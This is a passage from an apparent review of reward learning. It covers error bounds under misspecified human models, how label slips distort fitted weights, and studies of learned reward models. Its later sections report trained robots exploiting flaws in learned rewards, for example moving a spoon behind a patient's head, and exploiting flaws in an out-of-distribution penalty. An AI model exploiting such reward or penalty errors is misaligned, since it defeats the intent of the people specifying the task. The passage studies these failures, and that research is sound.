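expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Under this assumption, a better human model guarantees a smaller bound on the error. But the assumption can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues show that in a three-by-three grid, moving up can be the best action when a reward parameter is low or high but not in between.

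Pairwise choices have only two possible answers, so there are no tiny intervals to exploit. If the real choice probabilities differ from those of a softmax model by a small amount e on each question, the fitted θ differs from that model's θ by approximately

(average of p(1−p) x xᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of e x).

The curvature plays the same role as c. Where it is small, a small error in the probabilities has a large effect. Suppose someone follows the softmax rule except that they press the wrong key once in a hundred answers, and the learner repeats a single question forever:

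| True log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 3.56 |
| 8 | 4.56 |

The slip changes each choice probability by at most 1 percentage point. It hardly affects the fit for a close comparison, but it reduces the largest weight by almost half. To protect against occasional slips, a learner should therefore rely mainly on fairly close comparisons.

Hong and colleagues also tested their bound in simulations where the demonstrator underestimated the role of chance, cared too little about the future, or was still learning the task. In each case, smaller model errors went with smaller reward errors. The same was true when they imitated 10 people playing a lunar landing game. But each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learner couldn't mistake one feature for another. The experiments therefore provide little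 evidence about rewards with many features.

### High test accuracy and bad behavior

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what can happen with many features. They trained neural reward models on simulated comparisons of robot behavior, then trained a robot on each learned reward. With 52,326 comparisons and no labeling errors, they found:

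| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor moving the spoon in that direction rather than reducing its distance to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The model gave this behavior a higher reward than successful feeding, so the failure came from the reward model, not the robot's training.

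Tien and colleagues then added several kinds of noise to the labels, including softmax noise with β = 1, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the robots behaved much worse. On the feeding task's training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels, but it was further from the true reward in the situations the robot reached after training.

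This noise has exactly the form the learner assumed, so a false noise model can't explain the result. A correct noise model doesn't prevent this problem when the comparisons barely test some features. Held-out comparisons don't reveal the problem if they come from the same kinds of movements as the training data.

Training on a larger set of noisy comparisons also appeared to make behavior worse, which is surprising if the model is correct. One possible reason is that the larger dataset had little variety for its size, since its 52,326 comparisons were all the possible pairs of just 324 trajectories. Training a robot also gives erratic results, and Tien and colleagues averaged only three runs in their main experiments, so this finding needs more support than the others.

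The alarming and reassuring results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

| Result | What the learner estimates | What the data cover | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, worst case | Any reward parameters | A fixed set of actions, around which the person is biased | Error in the parameters |
| Hong and colleagues, bound | Parameters with curvature of at least c in every direction | Typical behavior of the person | Average error in the parameters |
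| Tien and colleagues | A neural network with many inputs | Movements that leave some inputs poorly tested | Behavior of a robot trained on the reward |

The most important differences are coverage and how the reward is used afterward. Hong and colleagues' bound assumes that the data constrain the reward in every direction. In the feeding task, the data contained almost no information about positions behind the head, and the robot was then trained to find whatever scored highest under the learned reward. Hong and colleagues avoid measuring behavior because a new environment can amplify even a small error in the reward.

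A learner can partly check coverage in advance. Pukdee and colleagues define a *connectivity* measure, which is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the answers the learner will later score. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general instructions. The two safety-focused datasets had the lowest connectivity, and the models trained on them were the least accurate, at 74% and 75%, compared with 78% and 82% for the others. The measure is only a rough guide, since the dataset with the highest connectivity produced the second most accurate model.

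Another precaution is to penalize the trained agent for straying from the training data, as is done with language models. When Tien and colleagues added such a penalty, using a network trained to recognize unfamiliar situations, the robots performed even worse. They had learned to exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.
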